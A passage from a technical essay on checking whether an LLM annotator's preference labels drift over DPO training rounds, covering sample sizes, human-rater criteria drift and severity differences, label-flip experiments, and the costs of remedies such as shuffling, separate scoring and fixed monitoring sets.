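$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.75\times0.25+0.70\times0.30)}{0.05^2}\approx1{,}250$$

pairs per round, or 3,750 over three rounds. A fall from 75% to 65% would need only about 325 per round.

Human errors hide part of any decline in the annotator's accuracy. Suppose the annotator picks the better answer with probability *a*, a human reader does so with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*). If *h* is 0.8 and the annotator's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, agreement falls only from 74% to 68%. Using the majority vote of three readers per pair raises *h* to about 0.9, so the same decline lowers agreement by eight points instead of six. This increases the number of human judgements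 to 11,250.

The annotator's agreement with human readers can also fall for a harmless reason. As the student catches up with the teacher, their answers become closer in quality, and people find it harder to agree too. Researchers should therefore measure in every round how often two human readers agree. If human agreement falls as much as the annotator's agreement with humans, the comparisons have probably become harder.

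The direction of the disagreements is even more informative. Suppose the annotator disagrees with the readers on 375 of 1,250 pairs. If its errors are balanced, it should favour the student in about 188 of those 375, and chance would rarely move that count by more than 20. If it favours the student in 260, it overrates the student by human standards.

### Human standards also shift

Human readers don't provide a fixed standard either. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine developers graded a language model's outputs while a tool turned their criteria into automatic checks. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two had required every name in a list to be a proper noun, but after seeing the model's outputs they accepted lists where most were. The paper calls this *criteria drift* and argues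 that more time wouldn't eliminate it, because people work out what they want partly by looking at outputs.

The same could happen over the training rounds. Readers who see mostly clumsy answers in the first round may reward any complete answer, then take completeness for granted by the third round and look for brevity. Their agreement with the annotator would then change even if its labels hadn't. The simplest protection is to collect the human judgements after training, showing the pairs in random order without revealing the round. If a developer needs results during training, each batch should include pairs from earlier rounds for the same readers to judge again.

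Using the same people matters because readers differ greatly in severity. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) analysed human ratings of an AI system that conducts job interviews. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined and took on about half of each batch, the raw scores stopped improving, although scores adjusted for reviewer severity rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. The adjustment relied on overlap between the reviewers and on the assumption that each kept the same severity. If all reviewers become stricter together, overlap can't reveal the change, and the system appears to get worse.

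*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions might shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, which averaging wouldn't cancel. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but has no data yet. Repeating old pairs in later batches would at least reveal such a shift, whatever its cause.

Asking people to confirm their labels is a poor check. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one, and people didn't object in 91% of them. This shows that a confident explanation is weak evidence for a label, so a second, independent judgement is more useful. The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were careless, because it tested whether people noticed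 a swap, not whether they would choose the same answer again.

Wu also trained reward models on preference data with deliberately reversed labels. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on held-out pairs, the usual quality measure, by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins changed about 40% of one model's preferences, while reversing the clearest 30% changed 23%. DPO students may respond differently, but the result is a good reason to report human agreement separately for close pairs, because overall agreement can hide a problem there.

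Anchors can also fail to reveal a loss of validity. *When the Target Domain Changes* (2026), a paper on English-language tests, describes how a test can keep its scale while the skill it is supposed to measure changes, and warns that standard monitoring may not detect this. The same could happen to the six-point rubric. Its early criteria help separate answers while the student still repeats itself or misses the question. Once every answer meets them, the remaining differences may lie in qualities the rubric doesn't cover, and all the anchors would still get their old scores.

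### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to shuffle the six answers in every query, which keeps position bias from pushing the teacher's average score in one direction. Position bias still affects individual labels, and shuffling doesn't correct for contrast or length effects.

Scoring each answer alone removes the influence of the other answers. The developer can store the teacher's scores and reuse them whenever a prompt returns. The annotator must score the student's answers alone too, so that both sets of scores share a scale. Separate scoring takes six queries per prompt instead of one, and it makes close answers harder to tell apart. When Yagubyan's two judges scored the closely matched answers separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The annotator faces similarly close answers once the student has caught up, and most of them would form no pair under a two-point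 margin. Stored scores also can't drift, which removes the problem but means the developer can no longer use drift as a warning sign.

Another option is to check the selected pairs by direct comparison. The annotator compares the two answers in both orders, and the pair stays in the training data only if the same answer wins both times. In the Llama run, checking the new pairs between student and teacher would have taken about 55,000 extra queries in the first round and 27,000 in the third, compared with roughly 21,000 per round for the ordinary scoring. The check removes labels that depend on order, but it also removes many close pairs whose labels were right. If the annotator prefers the wrong answer in both orders, the wrong label stays in the data. Repeating the queries doesn't correct this kind of error either, because it only shows more reliably which answer the annotator prefers. In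 Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 repeats on average to match the verdict of 50 trials with 95% probability.

Reused pairs would need new labels, so the annotator would have to score them again beside the current student's answers to the same prompts. The Llama run's third round has an estimated 23,300 old pairs, so this would take up to 23,300 more queries and could double the round's annotation cost. It could also double the time needed to generate the round's student answers, which Tsai and colleagues report as three to four hours on four high-end GPUs. Relabeling may also defeat the purpose of reuse, which is to keep the student from repeating early faults, because pairs whose preferred answer now scores below five would be dropped.

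A fixed monitoring set costs much less. With 784 prompts and three queries for each (the teacher answer alone, beside first-round answers, and beside current answers), it adds about 2,350 queries per round, or 11% of the ordinary scoring. Human comparisons are extra and are likely to be the largest expense. If developers adjust the annotator's instructions until scores on this set look stable, the set no longer tests those instructions independently.

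Monitoring also only detects a shift, and correcting one is difficult. If the teacher's average falls by 0.37 points while human agreement holds, the threshold of five has become too strict. But the scores are whole numbers, so the developer can only lower the threshold to four, which overcorrects. Averaging scores from several queries per prompt, with the answers in different orders, would allow a threshold of 4.6 but cost several times as much.
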